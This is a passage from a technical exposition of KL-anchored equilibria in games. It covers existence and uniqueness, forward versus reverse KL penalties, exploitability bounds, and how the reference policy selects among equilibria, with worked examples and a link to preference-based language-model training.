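Matějka and McKay's model also avoids the problem that plain logit had in the stop-or-continue game, where listing stopping twice made it more likely. Suppose a traveller can take a train or a bus, and we list the bus twice, as a red bus and a blue bus. If the traveller knows that the two buses are equally fast, the duplicate doesn't change the total chance of taking a bus in Matějka and McKay's model. An anchor can give the same result if we divide the bus's original weight between the two copies. In the stop-or-continue game, splitting the weight of stopping restores the 76% chance of continuing. A uniform anchor is therefore a substantive assumption, because its weights depend on how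 the researcher lists the actions.

A researcher who picks the anchor to match the data can fit any pattern of play in a single game, provided every action has positive probability. Setting τ(a) ∝ π(a) exp(−u(a)/λ) makes the pattern π an anchored equilibrium. Haile and colleagues found much the same for QRE with unrestricted disturbances. A good fit is therefore evidence for the model only if the anchor comes from a source other than the data being fitted, such as an imitation policy trained on other games.

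### Existence and uniqueness

Every finite game has at least one KL-anchored equilibrium, regardless of the number of players or whether their interests conflict. A player never uses an action to which their anchor gives zero probability, so we can ignore those actions. On the remaining actions, the reply formula is continuous in the other players' policies, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies as it did for QRE.

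A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one anchored equilibrium for given anchors and strengths, even if the two players' strengths differ. The proof is the same as for logit QRE, with KL penalties in place of the entropy bonuses. Adding the other player's penalty to each player's payoff makes the anchored game zero-sum without changing any best reply, and every best reply is unique. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves uniqueness for a game used to train language models. Sokota and colleagues prove it for a broader class of regularised zero-sum problems, which includes games with several moves.

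General-sum games can have several anchored equilibria, as the matching game does at λ = 0.3 with a uniform anchor.

When players move more than once, we must also decide whether the value of an early move includes later penalties. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes them and gives each stage its own penalty. Take the stop-or-continue game at λ = 1 with a uniform anchor at each choice. Continuing has an average payoff of 1.76, but the later choice carries a penalty of 0.33, so the player values continuing at 1.43 and does so 61% of the time. In the agent QRE, which leaves out later penalties, the figure was 68%.

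### Actions that the anchor rules out

If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, the player never chooses it, however high its payoff, because choosing it at all would make the penalty infinite. The player gives every action positive probability if the reference policy does. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that in every equilibrium of its own anchored game, players give positive probability to exactly the same actions as the reference policy.

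A player can never choose an action that their anchor gives zero probability, but may often choose one that it gives a tiny probability. In Heads and Tails at λ = 0.1, again with a uniform anchor for Column, Row must always play Heads if Row's anchor does. Column then almost never plays Heads, and Row earns almost nothing. If Row's anchor plays Heads 99.9% of the time, Row plays Heads only 41% of the time and earns about 0.61. As λ approaches zero, Row approaches the Nash equilibrium with the 99.9% anchor but stays at 100% Heads with the 100% anchor.

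Chen and colleagues see a benefit in this restriction for programs that learn from a fixed set of records, where estimates for rarely tried actions are unreliable and often too optimistic. An anchor based on the records keeps such actions rare. An action is certain to keep a negligible probability, whatever its estimated value, only if its anchor probability is exactly zero, although Chen and colleagues write that this also holds near zero. An action with an anchor probability of one in a million can become more likely than one with an anchor probability close to one if its estimated payoff is about 13.8λ higher. When λ is small, a modest error in the estimate could be enough.

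An action can end up with zero probability even when the imitation policy gives every action some chance. In Diplomacy, where a player gives orders to many units at once, Jacob and colleagues' program first sampled up to 30 of each player's most likely actions from an imitation policy, then looked for an equilibrium among those. Any action outside the sample therefore had zero probability at every λ, however good it was.

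### Why the direction of the penalty matters

Some methods use the forward divergence, KL(τ‖π), in place of the reverse divergence, KL(π‖τ). These are the usual names when τ is fixed and π varies (*On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, 2026). KL-anchored equilibrium as defined here uses the reverse divergence.

With the forward penalty, the best reply is

π(a) = λ τ(a) / (α − u(a)),

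where α is the number above every payoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, prove that this reply is unique when the anchor gives every action some probability.

Players choose bad actions far more often under the forward penalty. Suppose one action has a payoff of 1, another has a payoff of 0, the anchor chooses each half the time, and λ = 0.1. A player then picks the worse action about once in 21 choices under the forward penalty, compared with about once in 22,000 under the reverse penalty. As an action gets worse, its probability falls exponentially under the reverse penalty but only in inverse proportion to α − u(a) under the forward one.

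The reverse penalty also stops a player from adding actions that the anchor never uses, while the forward penalty stops a player from dropping actions that the anchor does use. If the anchor always picks the action that pays 0, a player with the reverse penalty must do the same, but a player with the forward penalty and λ = 0.1 picks the better action 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that allowing actions the anchor never takes makes it harder to learn from the anchor's records, because they contain no evidence about those actions.

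Researchers often call the reverse divergence "mode-seeking", because it favours policies concentrated on some of the anchor's likely actions, and the forward divergence "mass-covering". These labels apply when the policy comes from a restricted family, such as a small neural network that can't copy the anchor exactly. Without that restriction, and with no payoffs, the best policy under either penalty is the anchor τ itself.

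*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing itself, approximately solves the problem with the forward penalty, with a weight on the penalty that shrinks as the search examines more positions. Jacob and colleagues used this kind of search for chess and Go, but switched to the reverse penalty for Diplomacy because it was easier to analyse and implement. They report that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having some reasonable one. The example with two actions suggests that the choice would matter most for clearly bad moves, where the two formulas differ by orders of magnitude.

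### The same equilibrium in language-model training

Some methods for fine-tuning language models look for a KL-anchored equilibrium. Developers collect people's judgements about which of two responses is better, then train a preference model to estimate the probability that a person would prefer one response to another. Munos and colleagues use that probability as the payoff in a two-player game. Each player chooses a policy for answering prompts and incurs a KL penalty for departing from a reference model, which in their experiments is the model before this stage of training. They add the penalty because the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference model, or because developers may want to stay close to a model they know to be safe. They don't use it to predict human moves.

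Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the equilibrium in terms of logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. The equilibrium logit of a response y is its reference logit plus P(y ≻ π)/β. Here P(y ≻ π) is the probability that a person prefers y to a response drawn from the equilibrium policy π, and β is the weight on the penalty. Taking exponentials gives

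π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

which is the anchored reply with λ = β and τ = π_ref. Horwitz and colleagues call the result a quantal response equilibrium, although without a payoff adjustment it is a logit QRE only when the reference is uniform.

The two players' payoffs always add up to one, so the uniqueness proof applies. The game is also symmetric, so if the players swapped their equilibrium policies, the result would still be an equilibrium. Since there is only one equilibrium, both players must use the same policy, and developers can train a single model against itself.

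A game is useful here because group preferences can be cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people who each rank three responses consistently. Two people prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Without a penalty, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. If the reference model gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and β = 0.1, the anchored equilibrium gives them about 60%, 17% and 22%. The third response more than doubles its share because it usually beats the first, which the reference model favours, and the second response's share falls because it usually loses to the first.

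## How much can an opponent gain against an anchored policy?

An anchored player gives up some payoff to stay near the reference policy, and an opponent who knows this can exploit it. How much the opponent can gain depends on the anchor strength λ. When λ is small, no player can gain much by deviating from the anchored equilibrium. As λ grows, the players move closer to their anchors, until they are about as exploitable as the anchors themselves.

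### The most a player can gain by deviating

In an anchored equilibrium, no player can raise their own anchored payoff. Hold the other players fixed and write u(π) for the player's average payoff in the original game. Then for any other policy π′,

u(π′) − λ KL(π′‖τ) ≤ u(π) − λ KL(π‖τ),

which rearranges to

u(π′) − u(π) ≤ λ [KL(π′‖τ) − KL(π‖τ)].

The left side is what the player would gain in the original game by switching to π′. At least one best reply plays a single action a with certainty. The KL divergence of that policy from the anchor is log(1/τ(a)), so the gain is at most λ log(1/τ(a)). Jacob and colleagues prove this bound for two-player zero-sum games, using the player's least likely action under the anchor in place of a because the best reply isn't known in advance.

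With a uniform anchor over n actions, the bound is λ log n. The 2025 paper *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* includes this case. For example, in a game where each player has 30 actions, λ = 0.0029 keeps every player's possible gain below 0.01.

We can also calculate the gain exactly. The anchored reply formula implies that u(b) = λ log(π(b)/τ(b)) + λ log Z for every action b that the anchor allows. Subtracting the average of this expression over π from its value at the best of these actions, a, gives

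gain = λ [log(π(a)/τ(a)) − KL(π‖τ)].

*On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) proves the logit QRE version of the bound for any number of players. The exact gain can be much smaller than the bound. With two actions and a uniform anchor, the gain never exceeds about 0.28λ, while the bound is 0.69λ.

### Exploitability and rare actions

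In a two-player zero-sum game, adding the two players' bounds gives a bound on exploitability. In Heads and Tails with Row's 80% anchor, Row's least likely action has an anchor probability of 0.2 and Column's has 0.5, so exploitability is at most λ(log 5 + log 2), or about 2.3λ. At λ = 0.1 the bound is 0.23 and the actual exploitability is 0.098. At λ = 1 the bound is about 2.3, which is useless because payoffs in this game run from 0 to 2 and exploitability can't exceed 2.

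The bound grows by 2.3λ each time the anchor's probability of playing the best reply falls tenfold. This matters for imitation policies, which may give almost no probability to a strong move that people rarely play. With λ still at 0.1 and Column's anchor still uniform, exploitability is 0.098 when Row's anchor plays Heads 80% of the time, 0.32 when it plays Heads 99.9% of the time, and about 1 when it always plays Heads, in which case the bound is infinite.

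Long games weaken the guarantee further, because a player can deviate at every move. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio et al., 2023) proves that exploitability is at most λT log(1/ε) in a game of T moves whose reference policy gives every action a probability of at least ε. With 40 moves, ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 2.8. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, exploitability can't exceed 2 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing even with λ this small.

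### How far a policy can move from its anchor

The opposite bound is the familiar D/λ limit on divergence from the anchor, where D is the range of the player's payoffs. Jacob and colleagues prove a version for a player who is still learning. After T rounds of their algorithm, the player's average policy has a divergence of at most

(R/T + D)/λ,

where R is the player's regret, meaning how much more anchored payoff the best single policy would have earned over those rounds. With a suitable learning rate, regret grows only about as fast as log T, so the average regret R/T vanishes and D/λ remains.

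This bound is usually loose, because it allows for a player who gains the whole payoff range by leaving the anchor. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, replace the range with the exploitability of the anchors. As before, each player's equilibrium policy earns at least λ KL(π‖τ) more than their anchor would. Adding this up for Row and Column gives

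λ (KL for Row + KL for Column) ≤ u(π₁, τ₂) − u(τ₁, π₂),

where u is Row's payoff, and π₁ and π₂ are the equilibrium policies of Row and Column. The right side can't exceed the exploitability of the anchors, because that takes the best possible reply to each anchor instead of π₁ and π₂. If the anchors' exploitability is ε, the combined divergence is therefore at most ε/λ. Row's 80% anchor and Column's uniform one have an exploitability of 0.8, so at λ = 1 the combined divergence is at most 0.8. The actual figure is 0.17.

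Kubicek and colleagues then use this result to limit the exploitability of the anchored equilibrium itself, which is at most

ε + M √(4ε/λ),

where M is the largest absolute payoff. If M = 1, ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, the limit is 0.21. The bound based on rare actions would give at least 1.39 at that λ, since each player has two or more actions. A strong anchor can therefore guarantee low exploitability even when λ is large. For a weak anchor, we have to rely on a small λ.

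### Exploitability as λ changes

The table gives the anchored equilibria of Heads and Tails when Row's anchor plays Heads 80% of the time and Column's is uniform. Exploitability is the sum of the two players' worst-case shortfalls from the value of the game.

| λ | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads | Combined KL from anchors | Row's shortfall | Column's shortfall | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
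| infinite | 80.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 80.9% | 42.9% | 0.010 | 0.476 | 0.192 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 33.2% | 0.058 | 0.466 | 0.001 | 0.468 |
| 1.5 | 78.5% | 28.8% | 0.093 | 0.452 | 0.045 | 0.497 |
| 1 | 74.4% | 22.6% | 0.168 | 0.410 | 0.107 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 16.9% | 0.345 | 0.265 | 0.164 | 0.430 |
| 0.25 | 44.9% | 20.1% | 0.492 | 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.248 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 26.9% | 0.555 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.098 |
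| approaching 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.567 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ falls, combined divergence rises steadily, but exploitability drops from 0.800 to about 0.467, climbs to 0.517 near λ = 1, and then declines to zero.

Column's play causes the rise. As λ falls from infinity, Column plays Heads less often because Row plays it so much, and at λ ≈ 2.02 Column reaches the Nash probability of 1/3. At lower λ, Column plays Heads even less, which is profitable while Row still favors Heads but lets an opponent who always plays Tails exploit Column. Row's anchor keeps Row from doing so until λ is much smaller.

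Lowering λ can even make the players more exploitable than their anchors. Suppose Column's anchor is its Nash policy, which plays Heads 1/3 of the time, while Row's anchor still plays Heads 80% of the time. Together, the anchors have an exploitability of 0.467. At λ = 1, Row plays Heads 69% of the time and Column 14%, and exploitability rises to 0.55. It rises because Column leaves a policy that nobody could exploit in order to take advantage of Row.

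Combined divergence, by contrast, can never fall as λ falls, in any two-player zero-sum game where both players have the same λ. To see why, let (p, q) be the equilibrium at λ and (p′, q′) the equilibrium at a larger strength λ′, with combined divergences K and K′. At each equilibrium, no player gains by switching to their policy from the other one. Applying the first inequality of this section to both players gives

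u(p′, q) − u(p, q′) ≤ λ(K′ − K)
u(p, q′) − u(p′, q) ≤ λ′(K − K′).

Adding the two lines cancels the payoffs and leaves 0 ≤ (λ′ − λ)(K − K′), so K is at least as large as K′. Lowering λ therefore never brings the players closer to their anchors overall, but it is guaranteed to reduce exploitability only once λ is small enough for the bound to take effect.

### Why some exploitability remains

The exact formula for the gain also shows that, at any fixed λ above zero, exploitability is zero only if the anchors already form a Nash equilibrium. For the gain to be zero, the best action's log-ratio must equal KL(π‖τ), which is the average of log(π(b)/τ(b)) over the actions the player uses. That happens only if all the ratios are the same, so the policy must be the anchor itself. If the anchors do form a Nash equilibrium, the players have no reason to leave them at any λ. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors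 with uniform anchors is an example, because uniform play is its Nash equilibrium.

Sokota and colleagues tested a version of rock-paper-scissors where payoffs double if either player chooses scissors, so the Nash equilibrium plays rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Exploitability settled at a positive level when they held λ constant and went to zero when they gradually reduced it. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) likewise notes that a learning algorithm with a fixed reference policy is only guaranteed to reach a quantal response equilibrium, while one that keeps updating its reference can reach a Nash equilibrium.

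A fixed anchor close to a Nash equilibrium can still protect a player who would otherwise overreact to small errors. Suppose Row believes that Column plays Heads 34% of the time instead of 1/3. Row's best reply is to play Heads every time, which gains almost nothing if the belief is right and can lose the entire value of the game, 0.67, if Column responds by playing Tails. With an anchor at the Nash policy and λ = 0.1, Row instead plays Heads 38% of the time and gets at most 0.046 less than the value of the game.

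Kubicek and colleagues tested this on the same game with the names of the two actions swapped, and on rock-paper-scissors. They started with policies whose exploitability was below 0.02, then used an algorithm to recompute one player's policy, assuming the opponent's policy would not change. With a fixed anchor, the result stayed close to equilibrium. When the anchor followed the policy as it changed, the policy drifted toward a best reply, which an opponent could exploit. They warn that the fixed anchor's bound on exploitability covers only the part of the game being recomputed. If a player recomputes its policy separately at many points in a longer game, total exploitability may exceed that bound.

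### A larger example: Colonel Blotto

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Colonel Blotto. Two players each divide 10 coins among three fields, and the player with more coins on a field wins it. The player who wins more fields gets 1 and the other gets −1, while a tie gives both 0. The anchor is uniform over the 66 ways to divide the coins, so the anchored equilibrium is a logit QRE.

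The best reply to uniform play is to always divide the coins 4, 3 and 3. This wins against 33 of the 66 divisions, ties with 21 and loses to 12, so it earns 0.32 per game. Counting both players, the exploitability of uniform play is therefore 0.64.

As λ rises in the Blotto experiment, the policy moves closer to uniform and exploitability increases. Each player has 66 actions, and log 66 is about 4.2, so neither can gain more than 4.2λ by deviating from the equilibrium. When λ is below about 0.076, this bound is less than the 0.32 that an opponent can gain against uniform play. Blotto has 33 times as many actions per player as Heads and Tails, but for uniform anchors the bound is only six times as large because it depends on the logarithm of the number of actions.

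### Worst-case loss and the score against real opponents

Exploitability is measured against an opponent who knows the policy and plays the best reply to it. At λ = 1, Row plays Heads 74% of the time and earns only 0.26 against a Column who always plays Tails. Against a Column who tosses a coin, the same policy earns 0.87, more than the 0.67 that Row's Nash policy earns against any opponent. If some opponents always play Tails and the rest toss coins, Row's anchored policy earns more on average than the Nash policy as long as fewer than a third always play Tails.

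An opponent who doesn't know Row's policy has to learn it from Row's play, which is much easier when the policy is far from equilibrium. Column needs about five rounds to distinguish, at two standard errors, a player who chooses Heads 74% of the time from one who chooses it a third of the time. At λ = 0.1, where Row plays Heads 36.7% of the time, Column needs about 800 rounds, and even then gains only 0.03 per round compared with the value of the game. An exploitable policy is therefore a bigger risk in a long match against one attentive opponent than in single games against strangers.

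Programs can learn to be that attentive opponent. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program against a varied pool of weak opponents and let it use previous hands to decide how to play. It exploited weak opponents, including kinds it had not faced in training, without doing worse against equilibrium players.

In games with more than two players, even an equilibrium policy doesn't guarantee a good score. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without negotiation, in which each game had one program and six people. DORA, a program that looks for equilibria and learned only by playing itself, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but scored 13% in the tournament, slightly less than an equal share of one seventh.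 BRBot, trained as an approximate best reply to an imitation policy, scored 23%, although nothing in its training protected it from people who play differently from that policy. Two programs trained with anchors scored 26% and 27%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the results clearly separate DORA from the other three programs but don't show that the anchored programs were better than BRBot.

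When predicting the other players, the anchored programs also drew λ from a range, so that some of the predicted players stayed close to the human anchor, but they used a low λ when choosing their own actions. A program can therefore predict human-like play from others without being equally predictable itself.

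## How does the reference policy decide which equilibrium is played?

In Heads and Tails, the anchor's influence disappears as λ approaches zero, because the game has only one Nash equilibrium. Many zero-sum games have a range of equilibria, which all give the players the same average payoffs but can involve very different play. In these games, the anchor still matters when λ is tiny, because it determines which equilibrium the players approach.

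### A game with a duplicated action

Suppose Column can play Heads with either a gold coin or a silver coin, while Tails remains a single action. The coin's colour doesn't affect the payment. In equilibrium Column still plays Heads a third of the time, but can divide that third between gold and silver in any way.

A KL penalty settles the division. Gold and silver always have the same payoff, so the exponential factors in the anchored reply formula cancel, leaving

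π(gold)/π(silver) = τ(gold)/τ(silver)

at every λ. The table shows Column's play when Column's anchor gives gold 60%, silver 20% and Tails 20%, and Row's anchor is uniform.

| λ | Gold Heads | Silver Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 43.9% | 14.6% | 41.5% |
| 0.1 | 24.0% | 8.0% | 68.0% |
| approaching 0 | 25.0% | 8.3% | 66.7% |

Column gives up the anchor's excess of Heads, which Row could exploit, but keeps the three-to-one preference for gold, which costs nothing.

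### Why the players approach the closest equilibrium

In the limit, Column reaches the equilibrium policy with the smallest KL divergence from the anchor, known as the information projection of the anchor onto the set of equilibria. The same rule holds in every two-player zero-sum game where each player moves once, provided both players have the same λ and the anchors give every action positive probability.

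To see why, let p and q be the players' policies in the anchored equilibrium at λ, and let K be their combined divergence from the anchors. Let p* and q* be any Nash equilibrium, with combined divergence K*. Neither player can raise their anchored payoff by switching to their Nash policy. Adding the two inequalities gives

u(p*, q) − u(p, q*) ≤ λ(K* − K).

Row gets at least the value of the game by playing p*, and at most that value when Column plays q*, so the left side can't be negative. K is therefore at most K* for every λ. As λ approaches zero, the players approach the Nash equilibrium closest to the anchors. There is only one, because if two were equally close, their average would also be an equilibrium and would be closer than either.

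Equilibrium policies in these games are interchangeable, so in the limit each player ends at the equilibrium policy closest to their own anchor, regardless of the other player's anchor. Away from the limit, the other player's anchor also matters. At λ = 1, Column's play depended heavily on Row's habit of playing Heads.

A similar result is known in linear programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints. *An explicit analysis of the entropic penalty in linear programming* (Weed, 2018) shows that adding a reward for entropy always gives a solution with at least as much entropy as any optimal solution of the original problem. As the reward shrinks towards zero, the solution therefore approaches the original optimal solution with the most entropy.

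### What different references preserve

A uniform reference favors only randomness, so it leads to the equilibrium with the highest entropy. In the game above, Column then splits the probability of Heads evenly between gold and silver.

Using a human imitation policy as the reference carries human habits into the selected equilibrium. If people show gold three times as often as silver, and both pay the same, the equilibrium keeps that ratio. Habits that lose payoff persist only while λ is large enough to outweigh the loss. Researchers may also use a human reference for reasons other than human-like play. Jacob and colleagues note that AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, had a KL penalty toward a policy trained on human games, partly to help it explore and keep its strategies diverse.

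Using a precomputed Nash strategy as the reference limits how exploitable a player becomes, and is mostly useful against an opponent who isn't playing an equilibrium. *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) used such a reference to exploit a weak opponent without taking on too much risk. The player maximised its payoff against observed samples of the opponent's play, minus a penalty for straying from the Nash strategy. The opponent's strategy came from an equilibrium-finding algorithm stopped early, when the strategy's exploitability was still 0.1. With a weaker penalty, the player won more from this opponent but became more exploitable itself. Jacob and colleagues describe the penalty as a KL divergence, but it was a distance based on squared differences, which stays finite even for actions that the Nash strategy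 never uses.

The trade-off is easy to calculate in the original Heads and Tails game with a KL penalty. Suppose Column chooses by coin toss every time, and Row's anchor is the Nash policy.

| λ | Row plays Heads | Row's payoff against the coin-tosser | Row's payoff in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | 79% | 0.89 | 0.21 |
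| approaching 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |

Row gives up twice as much guaranteed payoff as it gains when Column tosses a coin. This ratio varies between games and opponents, so a suitable λ depends on how sure Row is that Column will keep tossing the coin.

The reference can also be the learner's own earlier policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round but doesn't permanently keep it near any fixed point. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solve an anchored game, use the solution as the next reference, and repeat. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games each round brings the policies strictly closer to equilibrium, and that the process converges to an exact Nash equilibrium without lowering λ. At least when the distance is a KL divergence, the proof assumes that the game has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability. In Heads and Tails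 at λ = 1, the combined divergence of the Nash policies from the current policies falls from 0.113 under uniform play to 0.074 after one round.

The starting reference can still affect which equilibrium the learner reaches. With gold and silver coins, each round leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so a learner who starts out three times as likely to choose gold as silver is still three times as likely to do so at equilibrium.

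### Tests in games with known equilibria

Three 2026 papers by Leal study equilibrium selection in games small enough to work out every equilibrium. They mostly use Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the learning method behind the Stratego program DeepNash. R-NaD periodically resets its reference policy to the current policy. The proof above covers a fixed reference in one-move games, but Leal states the projection rule for R-NaD as a conjecture.

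In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) compared R-NaD, starting from uniform play, with CFR+, which has no reference and averages its policies over the whole run. Leal tested them on 180 random games, each with one to three "safe" actions that always pay exactly the value of the game. Both methods converged in 162 games. R-NaD reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162, with an error of at most 0.0006, while CFR+ reached a less random one in 94% of them. More computation doesn't remove the difference, and in one game CFR+ moved further from the highest-entropy equilibrium as Leal increased the run from 2,000 to 200,000 rounds.

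Leal (2026) tried to choose which equilibrium is played by setting the reference policy, in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*. The experiments used four one-move games and Kuhn poker, in which two players each get one card from a three-card deck and can bet once. In all five games, a single number identifies each equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, it is how often the first player bluffs with the lowest card, which can be anywhere from never to a third of the time if the rest of the strategy adjusts to match. Leal set the reference to an equilibrium with a chosen value of this number, testing nine values per game with 20 random seeds each.

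When the algorithm reset its reference as usual, it ended an average of 0.007 from the target (95% interval 0.002 to 0.015), with a median exploitability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a fixed reference, the average distance was 0.002. The fixed-reference result mainly confirms that the algorithm works, since players anchored to an equilibrium should stay there at any λ. Leal also started the policy at one end of the Kuhn range with the reference at the other. The policy moved to the reference in both directions.

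References that aren't equilibria are a harder test of the projection rule. Leal built 75 of them by mixing equilibria with uniform play, kept each fixed, and compared the outcome with the projection. The regression slope was 0.969 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.987), and the average difference was 0.012. The interval excludes a slope of 1, so the rule is only a close approximation here, as expected at λ = 0.5, because the proof concerns the limit as λ goes to zero.

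With a uniform reference policy, the algorithm recovered the highest-entropy equilibrium to three decimals in three of the four one-move games and to within 0.006 in the fourth. In Kuhn poker, the first player bluffed 18.3% of the time, compared with 20.1% in the highest-entropy equilibrium. *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) explains that entropy barely changes near its peak in this game, so an equilibrium with 99.7% of the maximum entropy can still be 0.02 away from the peak. If the entropy is δ below its maximum and the peak has curvature κ, the distance is about √(2δ/κ). This formula gives 0.0204, and the measured distance was 0.0205. Lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.18 roughly halved the gap, but at 0.1 the algorithm cycled instead of converging.

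The formula accounts for the size of the gap but not for why the entropy falls short. The target also depends on how we add up divergence across decision points. Weighting them equally gives the 20.1% figure, while weighting them by how often play reaches them, as Leal does in the steering experiments, gives 21.6%.

### Where steering fails

Fixed references that aren't equilibria made the players exploitable. In Kuhn poker, lowering λ from 2 to 0.35 brought the bluffing rate close to the projection, but exploitability fell only from 0.25 to 0.085. For comparison, the first player's expected loss in equilibrium is 1/18, or about 0.056. In theory this exploitability disappears as λ goes to zero, but the algorithm became unstable at λ = 0.25 and exploitability rose again to 0.195.

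Steering also failed near the edge of the equilibrium set in the game whose entropy has the sharpest peak. When Leal set targets of 0.32 and 0.28, the algorithm ended near 0.186 and 0.196, respectively. Both results were equilibria with almost no exploitability, so checking exploitability wouldn't have revealed the error. Players anchored to an equilibrium should stay there, so the algorithm probably reset its reference before the policy had reached the target. A game with a two-dimensional set of equilibria had the same problem. Its median error over 21 targets was 0.0005, but the six targets nearest one edge had an average error of 0.139.

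The size of the learning steps also mattered. With the original settings, learning didn't converge in two of the one-move games. In a third, it reached near-equilibrium policies that differed widely from seed to seed, so a single run could have reached the predicted equilibrium by luck. Leal fixed this with smaller steps, chosen using only runs with uniform references.

Leal gave R-NaD a starting reference that wasn't an equilibrium but had a general tilt toward cautious actions. The projection rule predicted that the first player would bluff 2.9% of the time, but the algorithm settled at 11.5%. When the starting reference was the equilibrium with 10% bluffing, it settled at 10.7%. A policy that imitates humans is probably more like the general tilt than the equilibrium. Resetting such a reference can remove the exploitability, but it may also make the final equilibrium hard to predict. This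 was only one test in one small game, and all of Leal's experiments calculated payoffs exactly, which isn't possible in chess or Diplomacy.

### A human-like equilibrium has to exist

A human reference policy can produce human-like play with almost no exploitability only if the game has an equilibrium that resembles human play. In the original Heads and Tails game, people play Heads 60% of the time, but in the only equilibrium Row plays it 33% of the time. Playing more like people therefore makes Row somewhat exploitable.

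One of Leal's test games shows an intermediate case. Row wins 1 if the two players' coins match and loses 1 if they don't, but Row can also choose Safe, which gives 0. In every equilibrium, Row plays Heads and Tails equally often, and Safe can have any probability. Suppose people playing as Row choose Heads 45%, Tails 5% and Safe 50% of the time.

| Row's policy | Heads | Tails | Safe | KL of human play from this policy |
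|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0 |
| Closest equilibrium to the human anchor | 18.75% | 18.75% | 62.5% | 0.216 |
| Highest-entropy equilibrium | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.243 |
| Equilibrium that best predicts people | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.184 |

The human anchor selects an equilibrium that predicts people better than the highest-entropy one does, but no equilibrium can reproduce their preference for Heads over Tails. The selected equilibrium is also not the best predictor among the equilibria, because the penalty measures the divergence of the policy from human play, KL(π‖τ), while prediction error depends on the reverse divergence, KL(τ‖π). Playing Tails much more often than people do incurs a large penalty, so the selected equilibrium avoids both coins and plays Safe more often than people do.

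Chess may offer more room for human-like equilibria, because several moves in a position often lead to the same result under perfect play. Anchoring a policy to human play could influence which of those moves it favors without making it exploitable. The policy would still have to avoid the mistakes that turn a draw into a loss, even though people make them.

The choice between equilibria affects payoffs only against opponents who make mistakes. Leal tested the equilibria from R-NaD and CFR+ against players who folded or called too often. In Kuhn poker the largest difference in payoff was 0.018, which is small in absolute terms but about a third of the game's value. In the one-move games it was less than 0.01.

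### When equilibria differ in value

In general-sum games, the choice of equilibrium can change everyone's payoff. For example, suppose two players each earn 2 if they both play Heads, 1 if they both play Tails, and 0 otherwise, and each player's anchor plays Heads 20% of the time. If we start with a very large λ and gradually lower it toward 0, following the anchored equilibrium as it changes, the players end up always playing Tails and earning 1 each, although they could each earn 2 if both played Heads.

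If the anchors instead play Heads 40% of the time, the same procedure leads to both players always playing Heads. That equilibrium is the farthest of the three from the anchors, with a combined divergence of 1.83, compared with 1.02 for both playing Tails and 0.02 for the equilibrium where each plays Heads a third of the time. Heads has the higher payoff against an opponent who plays it more than a third of the time, so both players move away from the nearby mixed equilibrium. The projection proof fails here because it requires every equilibrium to give the players the same payoffs.

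The reference policy alone doesn't determine which equilibrium is played. At λ = 0.1 the game has an anchored equilibrium near each of the three Nash equilibria, so the result also depends on the algorithm and where it starts. Jacob and colleagues prove two bounds for their algorithm, but only the bound on distance from the reference policy covers general-sum games.

Staying near a human anchor can still be the better choice when the other players are people. If they nearly always play Tails, the best reply is Tails, even though everyone would earn more if they all switched to Heads. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which has to follow human drivers' conventions at a four-way stop.

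## How are anchored equilibria computed?

The anchored reply formula gives a player's best policy once we know how everyone else plays. In equilibrium each player's policy depends on the others', so we have to find all of them at once. The obvious method is to guess a policy for every player, use the formula to compute each player's reply to the others, and repeat with the new policies until they stop changing.

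### Why repeated replies can cycle

In Heads and Tails with uniform anchors, the method converges when λ = 1 and both players start at 50% Heads. Over the first four rounds, Row's probability of Heads goes to 62%, 53%, 47% and 52%, and Column's goes to 38%, 30%, 35% and 40%. They settle at the equilibrium of 52% for Row and 36% for Column.

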